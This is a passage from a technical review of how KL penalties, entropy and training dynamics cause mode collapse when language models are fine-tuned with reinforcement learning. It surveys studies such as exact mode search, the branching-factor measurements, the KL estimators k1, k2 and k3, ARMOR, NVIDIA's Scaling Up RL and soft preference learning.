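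Dymetman argues that with a small β, this difference drives the policy towards collapse. The objective weighs the difference in accuracy between two policies against β times their difference in KL. As β shrinks, any gain in accuracy eventually outweighs any increase in KL. If the most accurate policies the model can represent are also narrow, training will favour them over broader policies that make a few mistakes. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem.

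His test case is small enough to compute exactly. Each output is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible outputs. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine of them. The reference is correct about 35% of the time, so the filtered model's reverse KL from the reference is about 1.05 nats. The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0 nats. The policy can't represent the filtered model, because its third token can depend only on the second, not on the first.

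Dymetman trained this policy with exact gradients at different values of β:

| β | Entropy (nats) | Most probable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 at 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 at 99.6% |

Entropy fell from about 3.1 nats near the reference to 0.04. The pattern was similar across eight randomly generated references, with an average entropy of 0.23 nats at β = 0.02. The same kind of policy came much closer to the filtered model when trained on forward KL from that model, but it was correct only 39% of the time. A developer who wants accuracy might reasonably reject it.

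The policy's limited form explains the loss of six of the nine correct sequences, but the optimiser was responsible for the loss of two more. The policy can always be correct only if its second token determines its first, which limits it to at most three correct sequences. It can produce three, such as 000, 111 and 222, in any proportions. Keeping all three in the reference's proportions is as accurate as producing only 000 and has a lower KL, so it has a higher objective at every β.

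The objective only slightly penalised the policy for narrowing from three sequences to one. If the three are about equally likely under the reference, this adds 1.1 nats of KL, which at β = 0.01 is equivalent to 0.011 of reward. Dymetman also found collapse at small β when he removed the restriction and the policy could represent the filtered model. Early in training, the strong gradient towards correct answers moved the policy to nearly a single output before it could approach the target. Starting from a solution trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, which confirms that the result depends on the training path.

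### When the optimiser misses the target

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how such a path can arise. They study a policy that chooses directly among outcomes, with an adjustable score for each, and follow the exact gradient of expected reward. The odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

d/dt log( q(i)/q(j) ) = q(i) · a(i) − q(j) · a(j)

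where a(i) is outcome i's reward minus the policy's current average. If two correct answers earn the same reward, a(i) and a(j) are equal, and the more probable answer gets the larger boost. Its lead then increases the next boost.

Suppose a policy starts with 30% on correct answer A, 20% on correct answer B and 50% on a wrong answer. The filtered model would keep A and B in the ratio 60:40. Solving the equation shows that the policy's ratio is 83:17 when it reaches 99% accuracy and 93:7 at 99.9%. The drift towards A slows as mistakes become rare, because a correct answer's advantage over the average shrinks, but it never reverses without a penalty.

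With exact gradients and a positive β, the only stable policy in this setting is the target, so the ratio would eventually return to 60 : 40. Sinha and colleagues regard collapse as inevitable under expected reward and say that a KL penalty only opposes it and needs careful tuning, but "inevitable" is too strong once there is a penalty. The strength of the correction depends on β. In the example, at 99% accuracy and β = 0.001, the push towards A is about 18 times as strong as the penalty's pull back towards the reference's ratio. At the same accuracy with β = 0.05, the pull would be nearly three times as strong as the push.

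Real training also works from samples, so if B becomes so rare that it no longer appears in a batch, the update has no B output to reinforce. If the training program uses one of the faulty KL gradients Shah and colleagues identified, the pull toward the reference may be weaker than β implies, or zero on average.

GX-Chen and colleagues observed this kind of collapse in Qwen2.5-3B. They asked the model to choose randomly between 1 and 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds. Most runs reached a reward close to 1, but all except one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most settled on 1, which was more likely under the starting model, but some settled on 2.

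The paper uses this experiment to support its account of narrow targets, but its own formula implies that both answers should keep their original odds. A narrow target could explain the runs that ended on 1 only if the starting model already chose 1 almost every time. It can't explain the runs that ended on 2, because the target never favours the less likely of two equally rewarded answers, so at least those runs missed their target. If the starting model had been evenly split, collapse onto either answer would have added 0.69 nats of KL, a penalty equal to about 0.02 of reward at β = 0.03 and 0.0007 at β = 0.001.

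Changing the update could address this cause directly. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the current group of samples, which cancels the advantage that common outcomes have. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region despite an entropy bonus. The modified version covered all four and reduced the distance from the intended distribution by about 90%. On a four-dimensional grid, the reduction was only about 30%.

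*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* describes another update, which gives each choice a finite total reinforcement. In its example, "wedding" has a reward of 1 and "party" a reward of 0.5. The update adds these rewards to the model's initial scores and then stops, so two initially equal options end up at 62% and 38%. This is the KL-regularised target at β = 1. The drawback of avoiding collapse this way is that the policy still chooses the worse option more than a third of the time.

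### Changing the target by changing the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the standard objective but correct the reward so that all good outputs become equally likely under the target. They set a threshold for a good output and choose an anchor z, the good output in the batch that the reference finds most probable. The reward of every other good output y becomes

R(z) + β · ( log p(z) − log p(y) )

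Substituting the corrected reward into the formula for the optimum cancels p(y), so every good output gets the same weight as the anchor. At β = 0.001, a good output 10 nats less probable than the anchor receives only 0.01 of extra reward. In the "1 or 2" experiment, many runs with this correction gave the two answers nearly equally often and still followed the required format.

Equal probability makes sense for two numbers, but it's a questionable target for long responses. There are far more strange ways to reach a correct answer than natural ones, and a reward that checks only the final answer would accept them all. Among the outputs that pass, the correction removes the higher probability the reference gives to natural wording, so the quality of the target depends on how much of a response's quality the reward measures. Training may stop well before the policy gets close enough to the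 target for this to matter.

The paper's chat experiment used a learned reward model instead of a right-or-wrong check. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. They tested their correction against GRPO and RLOO, a simpler method that compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. A different reward model scored the results on separate test prompts.

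| Training | Test reward | Distinct responses out of 10 | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| Corrected reward, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| Corrected reward, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The corrected reward gave higher test scores and more distinct responses than either ordinary method. But with reverse KL, the gain in distinct responses was about the size of the standard error, and semantic diversity was the lowest in the table. Ordinary training hardly reduced the number of distinct responses here, so the experiment is a weak test of whether the correction prevents severe collapse.

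## Measurements of mode probability, entropy and KL in real models

Whether a real policy can collapse at a small reverse KL depends on three quantities: the negative log probability of the reference's most likely responses, the entropy of its responses, and the KL that training produces. Researchers have measured all three, but rarely in the same model.

### Exact search for the most probable response

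A search can sometimes find a model's most probable response with certainty, without listing every possible response. Stahlberg and Byrne applied such a search to translation models in 2019. Adding a token can never make a response more probable, so once the search has found a complete response with a probability of 1 in 5,000, it can discard every unfinished response less probable than that, along with all its continuations. The probabilities of all unfinished responses of a given length sum to at most 1, so at most 5,000 of that length can remain.

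Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, reduced the memory this search needs and ran it on models with 7 billion parameters. They used LLaMA-7B, a base model, and two models that other groups had fine-tuned from it to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco. The prompts were 1,000 instructions from a public collection. On 70.7% of them, LLaMA-7B's most probable response was an empty reply, in which the model ends its turn before writing anything. Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, a doctoral thesis, also gives the average probability of that reply:

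| Model | Prompts with an empty mode | Probability of an empty reply | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1.1 in 10,000 | 9.1 |
| Alpaca | 16.0% | 1.8 in 100,000 | 10.9 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 2.5 in 1,000,000 | 12.9 |

The probabilities are geometric means, so the last column is the average surprise over prompts. A policy that always gave an empty reply would therefore have an average KL of about 9 nats from LLaMA-7B. Users would rarely notice that this reply is the mode, because it appears only about once in 9,000 samples.

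### How a little noise produces a bad mode

Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a useless mode. Suppose a scientific paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but a fraction ε of the training examples instead contain one of ten equally common bad texts. Each good abstract then has probability (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad text has probability ε/10, so a bad text is the mode unless ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, the same calculation gives a threshold of one third, because the probability is split among fewer good answers.

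Real training data contain this kind of noise. In one version of Europarl, a collection of translated parliamentary debates, about 0.39% of 1.9 million German passages have an empty English translation. A model that learned this rate would assign an empty translation a surprisal of only 5.5 nats. In a Chinese–English translation model, Yoshida and colleagues found that the mode was empty for 57.7% of 2,002 source sentences, more often for long sentences than for short ones. The probability of an empty translation fell slightly with length, but the probability of any particular good translation fell faster.

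A small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on clean data to finish five-sentence stories still had an empty mode for 28.7% of them, so noise doesn't explain every case. Yoshida attributes this to model error, which probably arose because fine-tuning had not fully replaced the original model's probabilities for ending a text.

Some nonempty modes were also degenerate. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder tag for a missing output. That tag appears in only 28 of Alpaca's 52,000 training examples. When Yoshida blocked LLaMA-7B from giving an empty reply, 17.2% of its modes were a LaTeX command that closes a block of code. A reference can therefore have several stock outputs that take little KL to collapse onto, and filtering out one may leave the others.

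### The likeliest acceptable response

An empty reply usually earns no reward, so a policy has little to gain by collapsing onto it. The more relevant quantity is the surprise of the most likely response that earns a reward. It can't be lower than the surprise of the mode, but it may not be much higher.

The best evidence comes from short outputs, where Yoshida could search for the most probable text of a given length. For a story about a father who buys his daughter a telescope, the empty ending had a surprise of 7.8 nats, and the most likely six-token ending, "Sarah never looked back," had 8.0. For another story, the mode was already a sensible sentence about a girl choosing a puppy, at 6.6 nats. For a news headline about a bombing in Thailand, an empty translation had a surprise of 7.9 nats and a fluent 12-token translation had 9.6. In these examples, a policy could therefore collapse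 onto one acceptable sentence at a KL of roughly 7 to 10 nats.

For some prompts, the search on the instruction-following models gives an upper limit on the KL needed to collapse onto an acceptable response. A non-empty mode must be at least as probable as the empty reply, so collapsing onto it takes no more KL than collapsing onto the empty reply, which takes an average of 11 to 13 nats across all prompts. Yoshida examined ten randomly chosen non-empty modes from each model and judged nine of Alpaca's and eight of Guanaco's to be high quality, though some contained factual errors.

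However, these prompts mostly have a clear answer, so they have little diversity to lose. For example, when asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, Alpaca had a mode consisting of 151 tokens of the preamble. Open-ended prompts, where diversity matters more, tended to have empty modes. For those prompts, the search shows only that an acceptable response has at least as much surprise as the empty reply.

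Length is the main reason to expect a higher figure. In an illustration from *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the most probable sequence has a probability of 1 in 5,900 after 10 steps, so collapsing onto it would take 8.7 nats. After 100 steps, the probability is 1 in 10³⁷ and collapse would take 85 nats. Exact search is also infeasible at that length, because up to 10³⁷ openings could remain after pruning. Yoshida and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens in their search for fixed-length modes. Nobody seems to have published an exact mode search on the larger models of 2025 and 2026.

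A refusal is a more worrying target than an empty reply because it is short, has standard wording and can earn a reward for safety. Yoshida suggests that a refusal could be the mode even when the model refuses only 1% of the time. If every refusal had the same wording, collapsing onto it would take 4.6 nats of reverse KL. This is the closest real counterpart to the stock reply in Example A, but Yoshida raises the possibility without measuring it.

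On reasoning tasks, the responses that earn reward may also rank well below the reference model's most probable response. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that, among responses to the same prompt, more probable ones are not consistently more likely to be correct. Collapsing onto a correct response could therefore take much more KL than collapsing onto the mode.

### Entropy measured as a branching factor

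The most detailed entropy measurements come from Yang and colleagues' study of the branching factor. They sampled 50 responses per prompt from Llama models at temperature 1. At each step, they kept only the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability. For short responses, they added up the exact entropies of these truncated distributions. This takes too much memory for long responses, so for those they added up the negative log probabilities of the sampled tokens. They then divided each total by the length of the response, averaged over responses and took the exponential.

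Average surprise per token can be used to estimate average entropy per token because the two converge as a response gets longer. This holds even though language models don't meet the usual assumptions of convergence theorems, such as statistics that stay the same throughout the text. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the variation in the estimate fell to a practical level within about 20 tokens.

Entropy is the log of the branching factor, so the two- to fivefold fall in branching factor after instruction tuning and preference training lowers entropy by about 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token, or 70 to 160 nats over 100 tokens. At the start of some responses, the branching factor falls from 12 to 1.2, which lowers entropy from 2.5 to 0.2 nats per token.

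These figures understate entropy. A small sample misses rare responses that lead into unusual text, and truncation removes the improbable tokens that can hold most of the entropy. In Example B, the top token has a probability of 0.9, so it would be the only token left after truncation. The branching factor would then be 1, which means zero entropy, although the full distribution has 101.6 nats. Yang and colleagues regard the ratio between a base model and its tuned version as more reliable than either absolute value. They also warn against comparing raw values across model families, because each family tokenizes text differently.

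The size of the gap depends on the task and the sampling settings. On science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base Llama-3-70B, 1.28 for its instruction-tuned version, and 1.23 for a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Over 1,000 tokens, these branching factors correspond to entropies of 270, 247 and 207 nats, so even the most concentrated model was far from always giving the same response.

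High entropy doesn't guarantee varied content. In July 2023, Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a haiku 20 times at temperature 1, and 17 of the poems contained the string "whispers".

### Which stage of training removes the entropy

Comparing a base model with a finished one does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues therefore measured successive checkpoints from an open training pipeline on a story-writing task:

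| Stage | Branching factor | Entropy per token (nats) | Entropy of a 500-token story (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before supervised fine-tuning | 4.05 | 1.40 | 699 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.35 | 0.85 | 427 |
| After preference training | 2.17 | 0.77 | 387 |

The last row applies to both PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. On these figures, supervised fine-tuning accounts for almost nine tenths of the entropy loss. Lambert notes that the reference for a KL penalty is most often the instruction-tuned model. In this pipeline, such a penalty would measure divergence from a model that has already lost about 39% of its entropy, so it could only limit further loss.

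Supervised fine-tuning and DPO reduce the branching factor by different amounts in different models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 14.9% from supervised fine-tuning and 25.6% from DPO.

Entropy also tends to fall as a response proceeds, in both base and tuned models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued, for both kinds of model. A comparison between two models therefore has to use the same positions in the response, or a difference in length could look like an effect of training.

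### Are the low-entropy paths already in the base model?

Yang and colleagues' test, in which a small tuned model supplied words, suggests that they are, but it doesn't show how much KL a policy needs to reach them. The KL adds up over the supplied words. Always inserting five words that each have a base probability of 5% would take 15 nats, and five words with a probability of 0.1% each would take 35.

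*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares token distributions more directly. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, using the trained models' own responses to competition mathematics problems. The version trained with DAPO, a recipe with no KL penalty, had a next-token distribution that barely differed from the base model's at more than 83% of positions. The version trained with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe, barely differed at more than 98%. The average difference was largest near the beginning of a response and rose again, by less, near the end.

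The few changed positions had a large effect on accuracy. When the team inserted a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's responses, accuracy rose progressively towards the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's responses lowered accuracy to the base level. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions, so not all fine-tuning makes such sparse changes.

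A response can have a large total KL even if the next-token distribution changes substantially at only a small fraction of positions. The team measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL of each distribution from their midpoint and can never exceed 0.69 nats. It can't be converted into reverse KL, but it sets a lower bound on it. By Pinsker's inequality, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.1 between two full next-token distributions requires a reverse KL of at least 0.04 nats. A hundred such positions would add at least 4 nats while making up only 1% of a 10,000-token response.

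### KL per token and KL per response

Training reports often give KL per token. If every response has the same length, multiplying by that length gives KL per response. If lengths vary, the conversion depends on how the program averaged the KL.

Suppose a batch contains one response of 100 tokens and one of 900, each with an estimated KL of 5 nats. Dividing the total of 10 nats by all 1,000 tokens gives 0.01 nats per token, and multiplying by the average length of 500 tokens recovers the 5 nats per response. But a program may instead calculate KL per token for each response and then average the two results. The short response has 0.05 nats per token and the long one 0.0056, for an average of 0.028. Multiplying that by 500 gives 14 nats, nearly three times the true value. A per-token figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives response lengths and the method of averaging.

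### What k1, k2 and k3 report

Programs use one of three formulas, called k1, k2 and k3, to estimate KL from sampled responses. The table applies them to two policies from earlier examples. One answers red, blue and yellow with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, compared with 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for the reference. The other always gives the stock reply from Example A.

| Estimator | Formula | If the sample is red | If it is blue or yellow | Average for the colour policy | Stock-reply policy |
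|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log(q/p) | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 | 6.91 |
| k2 | ½ · (log(q/p))² | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 23.86 |
| k3 | p/q − 1 + log(q/p) | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 5.91 |
| True reverse KL | | | | 0.19 | 6.91 |

The k1 estimator is right on average, but single samples can be negative even though KL never is. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that the estimator's high variance can make even the overall estimate negative. It also proposes a Rao–Blackwellized version, which reduces variance by replacing part of the random sampling with an exact average.

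The k3 estimator, which is common in GRPO, is never negative and usually varies less. It is 1 nat too low for the stock-reply policy because that policy can no longer produce everything the reference can. Summing k3 over many tokens can make the shortfall much larger, as in the collapsed version of Example B.

The k2 estimator works well only when the two models are close. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that k2 had a smaller error than k1 with few samples but a larger one with many, because extra samples don't remove its bias. For the stock-reply policy, the k2 estimate is more than three times the true KL.

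All three formulas assume that the samples come from the current policy, but many training systems save time by generating responses with a slightly older copy of it. In that case, k3 is still non-negative but estimates neither direction of KL, according to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*.

Tang and Munos also showed that, for a single choice, differentiating GRPO's k3 penalty gives the gradient of forward KL (which they call reverse KL). Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient of reverse KL, even though k2 is a biased estimate. A GRPO run can therefore log a fair estimate of reverse KL while the gradient of its penalty is closer to that of forward KL. The match is even looser for whole responses, because a token-by-token loss ignores how each token affects the divergence later in the response. Shah and colleagues compared k1 and k3, each in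 the reward and in the loss, and found that only k1 in the reward gave an unbiased gradient of the KL between whole responses.

### How much KL training uses

Published figures in nats per response come mostly from early work on human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward model, using models from the GPT-3 family and a larger reward model in place of human judges. Their best-of-n experiments went up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats by the common formula, and then to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

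Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They concluded that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise. Some changes to a policy raise the KL without affecting the reward, while "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could change behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

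Ziegler and colleagues used KL targets of 6 and 10 nats for 24-token continuations, or about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. At those rates, a 1,000-token response would have a KL of 250 to 420 nats, so a limit of 10 nats is far stricter for long responses than for 24-token continuations.

Recent papers on reasoning models rarely state KL in nats per response, though some make relative comparisons. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on a new task. They found that reinforcement learning tends towards solutions with a small KL from the base model, while supervised fine-tuning can end arbitrarily far away. They also found that the KL measured on the new task determined how much the model forgot of its earlier skills.

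This tendency would favour diversity if it held exactly, because the filtered model has the smallest reverse KL of any policy that is always correct. But when GX-Chen and colleagues trained models to choose between 1 and 2, most runs collapsed onto one answer, so reinforcement learning doesn't always find the solution with the smallest KL.

If a paper gives β but not the KL, we can still calculate an upper bound on the KL. If training raised the objective, the penalty can't have exceeded the gain in reward, so the KL from the starting model is at most that gain divided by β. For a run that raises accuracy from 40% to 70%, the bound is 6 nats at β = 0.05 and 300 nats at β = 0.001. The actual KL may be far lower, and the bound fails if a faulty gradient prevents the program from optimising the stated objective.

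### The three quantities side by side

The table lists the main figures. Only the best-of-n row applies to every model, because its formula is an upper bound on the KL that depends only on n.

| Quantity | Value | Model and task | Directly comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise of an empty reply | 9.1, 10.9 and 12.9 nats | LLaMA-7B, Alpaca and Guanaco, on instructions | Each other |
| Surprise of the likeliest acceptable ending | 6.6 and 8.0 nats | Fine-tuned GPT-2 (345 million parameters), on two stories | Each other |
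| Entropy before and after preference training | 0.85 and 0.77 nats per token | Open training pipeline, on story writing | Each other |
| KL targets in preference training | 6 and 10 nats | GPT-2 (774 million parameters), on 24-token continuations | Each other |
| KL of best-of-n, at n = 1,000 and 60,000 | At most 6 and 10 nats | Any model | All rows in nats per response |

No model has all three kinds of measurement, so the table can't show that any particular run could have collapsed within its KL. But for one-sentence outputs, the surprise of an acceptable response is about the same as the KL that Ziegler and colleagues allowed, so that much KL would probably permit total collapse on a similar task.

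For long responses, a KL limit of 10 nats is small compared with an entropy of several hundred nats, and total collapse onto a single full-length story would probably take much more. Within that limit, a model could still collapse onto a short stock reply, or lose much, but not all, of its entropy over many tokens.

A developer could measure all the necessary quantities in one model without an exact search for the most probable response. Sampling a few hundred responses from both the reference and the policy, and scoring the policy's responses under both models, gives estimates of the two entropies, the cross-entropy and the KL. The response made from the reference's top token at each step gives an upper limit on the KL needed for total collapse. If that response would also earn a high reward, the limit applies to an output that training might favour.

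## Training experiments that vary the penalty

Since no model has all three measurements, the practical evidence on the penalty comes from experiments that change it. These experiments vary the coefficient β, weight the penalty's entropy and cross-entropy terms separately, or replace reverse KL with another divergence.

### The coefficient

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, peaked at 37% after 140 steps and then fell, even though training reward and response length kept rising. The team then made the best checkpoint the reference model and resumed training from it with the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

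With β at 0.1 or below, accuracy improved briefly and then collapsed, so the penalty only delayed the fall. With β at 1, accuracy held steady but stopped improving. When Huang and colleagues used the original base model as the reference, performance deteriorated rapidly.

They measured KL in both directions after 100 steps of resumed training. A larger β reduced the reverse KL sharply but the forward KL much less, leaving it disproportionately large. They conclude that the policy had collapsed onto a narrow set of "shortcut" solutions, which reverse KL barely penalises.

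However, this result is better evidence of lost coverage than of lost entropy, because they did not report entropy and a large forward KL doesn't establish that it fell. Best-of-16 sampling has a reverse KL of 1.84 nats and a forward KL of 15 − log 16, or 12.2 nats, yet it removes less than 2% of the entropy in Example B. Conversely, the partial collapses described earlier remove much of the entropy while forward KL stays low.

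It is also unclear whether the direction of the KL caused the failure. The main runs used the k3 estimator in the loss, and Tang and Munos's analysis implies that the gradient of this penalty is closer to that of forward KL. Huang and colleagues repeated the runs with k2, which gives the gradient of reverse KL at each token, and saw the same pattern. If that analysis applies here, a penalty resembling forward KL and one resembling reverse KL failed in the same way.

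The formula for the optimal policy predicts neither the collapse nor the stagnation. Apart from a penalty on overlong responses, the reward depended only on correctness, so at any β the optimal policy keeps the reference's correct solutions in the same proportions relative to one another. Even at β = 1, it would raise a 40% success rate on a problem to 64%. Both failures therefore probably come from the path that training takes, or from poor generalisation to problems outside the training set.

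Training on samples from the reference did prevent the collapse. The ARMOR method adds one correct response from the reference to each group of sampled responses and optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference. The added responses stabilised training on their own, but the mixture alone did not. With both, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 45.8% over 200 further steps, and pass@16 rose from 60.5% to 62.3%. The starting figures are from the best DAPO checkpoint, so the comparison shows that ARMOR maintained coverage but does not measure how much coverage the KL-penalised runs lost.

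Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) judged the penalty more favourably, using a much smaller coefficient. In *Scaling Up RL*, they started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason from a larger model's outputs, and trained it on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. In one comparison, they ran GRPO with no penalty and with β = 0.0001. Without the penalty, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. The penalty reduced the drop, as did two alternatives: a looser upper limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability, and an entropy bonus that switches on when entropy falls below a target.

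At β = 0.0001, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy offsets 100 nats of KL, so this penalty hardly restricts which policies are worth reaching. It more likely slowed the loss of entropy by pulling the policy slightly but steadily toward the reference model during training. Liu and colleagues plotted both KL and entropy, but they compared entropy over time, not at equal KL. They also found that limiting how far an update could lower a token's probability kept entropy higher but gave worse results.

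The NVIDIA result only partly conflicts with ARMOR. The main NVIDIA run combined the penalty with the looser update limit, and its validation scores still eventually fell, sharply on programming problems. Liu and colleagues restored progress by replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimiser, which they did several times. ARMOR also worked better when its reference was updated periodically.

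Because of these resets, the logged KL measures divergence only from the latest reference, so a small value guarantees little about diversity relative to the original model. Suppose that in each of three stages the policy discards outputs holding 90% of the current reference's probability, and the reference is reset to the policy after each stage. The logged KL never exceeds 2.3 nats, but the final policy is 6.9 nats from the original model and produces only outputs that together had a thousandth of the probability under that model.

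*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* studies a much simpler setting, where the number of correct answers is known. A one-layer transformer learned to find paths through a random graph of 100 nodes, first from examples and then by policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a valid path. The paper measures diversity as the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples for the same start and destination. Without a KL penalty, training accuracy reached 100% while diversity kept falling, until the model gave only one path for each pair of start and destination. Larger KL coefficients preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy.

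The paper also proves that diversity keeps declining, on average, after the policy has stopped making mistakes. Every sampled path then earns the same reward, so the scores that determine the next node follow a random walk with no average direction. Such a walk tends to move away from an even split if it starts there. The proof depends on rewarding each correct path without subtracting an average. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a group whose answers are all correct produces no update, and this kind of drift stops. Drift can still occur while the policy makes some mistakes, as in Sinha and colleagues' analysis.

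With a penalty, a stable policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each next node by e^(v/β), where v is the chance that the node leads to a valid path. Under the theorem, a node's probability can instead be zero. Once a policy has effectively stopped choosing a node, it no longer produces the samples the penalty would need to restore it. This suggests that a penalty preserves nodes better if it is applied before the policy stops choosing them.

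In another test, some of the start–destination pairs were new to the model. A strong penalty prevented it from learning them, while training with no penalty made it forget pairs it had learned earlier. A penalty coefficient of 0.0001 gave the best balance. The experiments support the idea that a penalty can preserve diversity, but they measure diversity in paths and accuracy, so they don't show how much entropy the model loses for a given amount of KL.

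### Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy

The KL penalty gives the entropy and cross-entropy terms the same weight. Changing their ratio tests what each contributes. If τ is the weight on entropy relative to the weight on cross-entropy, the objective becomes

J(q) = E_{y∼q}[R(y)] + τβ · H(q) − β · H(q,p)

and the optimal policy is

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1/τ) · e^(R(y)/(τβ))

This is the ordinary target with every probability raised to the power 1/τ and renormalised. Setting τ = 1 gives the standard objective, while a larger τ flattens the target and a smaller τ sharpens it.

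Soft preference learning, proposed by Slocum and colleagues, uses values of τ above 1. They illustrate it with two answers, one of which 80% of people prefer. A reward model that fits these preferences scores the popular answer higher by log 4, or 1.39. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the ordinary target has odds of 4¹⁰, about a million to one, so the popular answer gets 99.9999% of the probability. This near-total collapse has a KL of only 0.69 nats. With τ = 10, the odds are 4 to 1, which matches the population's preferences.

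An ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 would also give 4 to 1 here, but the two methods differ when the reference already favours one answer. If it favours the popular answer by 10 to 1, the ordinary penalty gives odds of 40 to 1, while soft preference learning gives about 5 to 1. Separate weights therefore let a developer keep a spread of answers without keeping much of the reference's bias.

In their chat experiment, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preferences using soft preference learning, a version of DPO, with β = 0.1 and values of τ from 1 to 11. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 test prompts, measured the distance between the responses' embeddings, and had a language model judge how much the responses differed in logic and in content. They then paired each of these three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. Soft preference learning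 gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a higher sampling temperature in all nine pairings. It was best in six when compared with a wider set of sampling methods.

The trained models can't have been close to the theoretical optimum at high τ. In Example B, τ = 2 would lower the top token's probability from 90% to 9% at every position if all rewards were equal, so most of the text would be unusual tokens. But the models Slocum and colleagues trained did not produce mostly nonsense even at τ = 11. One likely reason is that the DPO-style loss only compares pairs of real responses, so it never directly rewards the policy for spreading probability over random text.

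The benefit on mathematics depended on the difficulty of the problems. Slocum and colleagues trained a different version of Mistral-7B on a broader set of preferences and sampled 128 solutions to each problem in two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (harder problems). The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once.

| Problems | DPO | DPO, sampling temperature 1.1 | τ = 1.1 | τ = 1.2 |
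|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, hard | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| MATH, medium | 69.1 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 67.0 |

Ordinary DPO was best on medium problems, and the best τ for hard problems differed between the benchmarks. With a single attempt, DPO solved 9.0% of medium GSM8K problems, compared with 5.8% at τ = 1.1. Adding min-p sampling, which removes very unlikely tokens, made DPO the best method on hard GSM8K problems too. Soft preference learning therefore has an advantage on hard problems, but that advantage depends on the sampling method.

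Part of the gain came from less repetition. Between 30% and 40% of DPO's 128 solutions to a problem repeated an earlier one. For a given success rate per attempt, repetition among independent samples doesn't change pass@128, so flattening the distribution must also have changed how often the policy was right on some problems. Slocum and colleagues argue that flatter distributions lower accuracy on easy problems, which many attempts will solve anyway, but improve the chance of solving hard ones.

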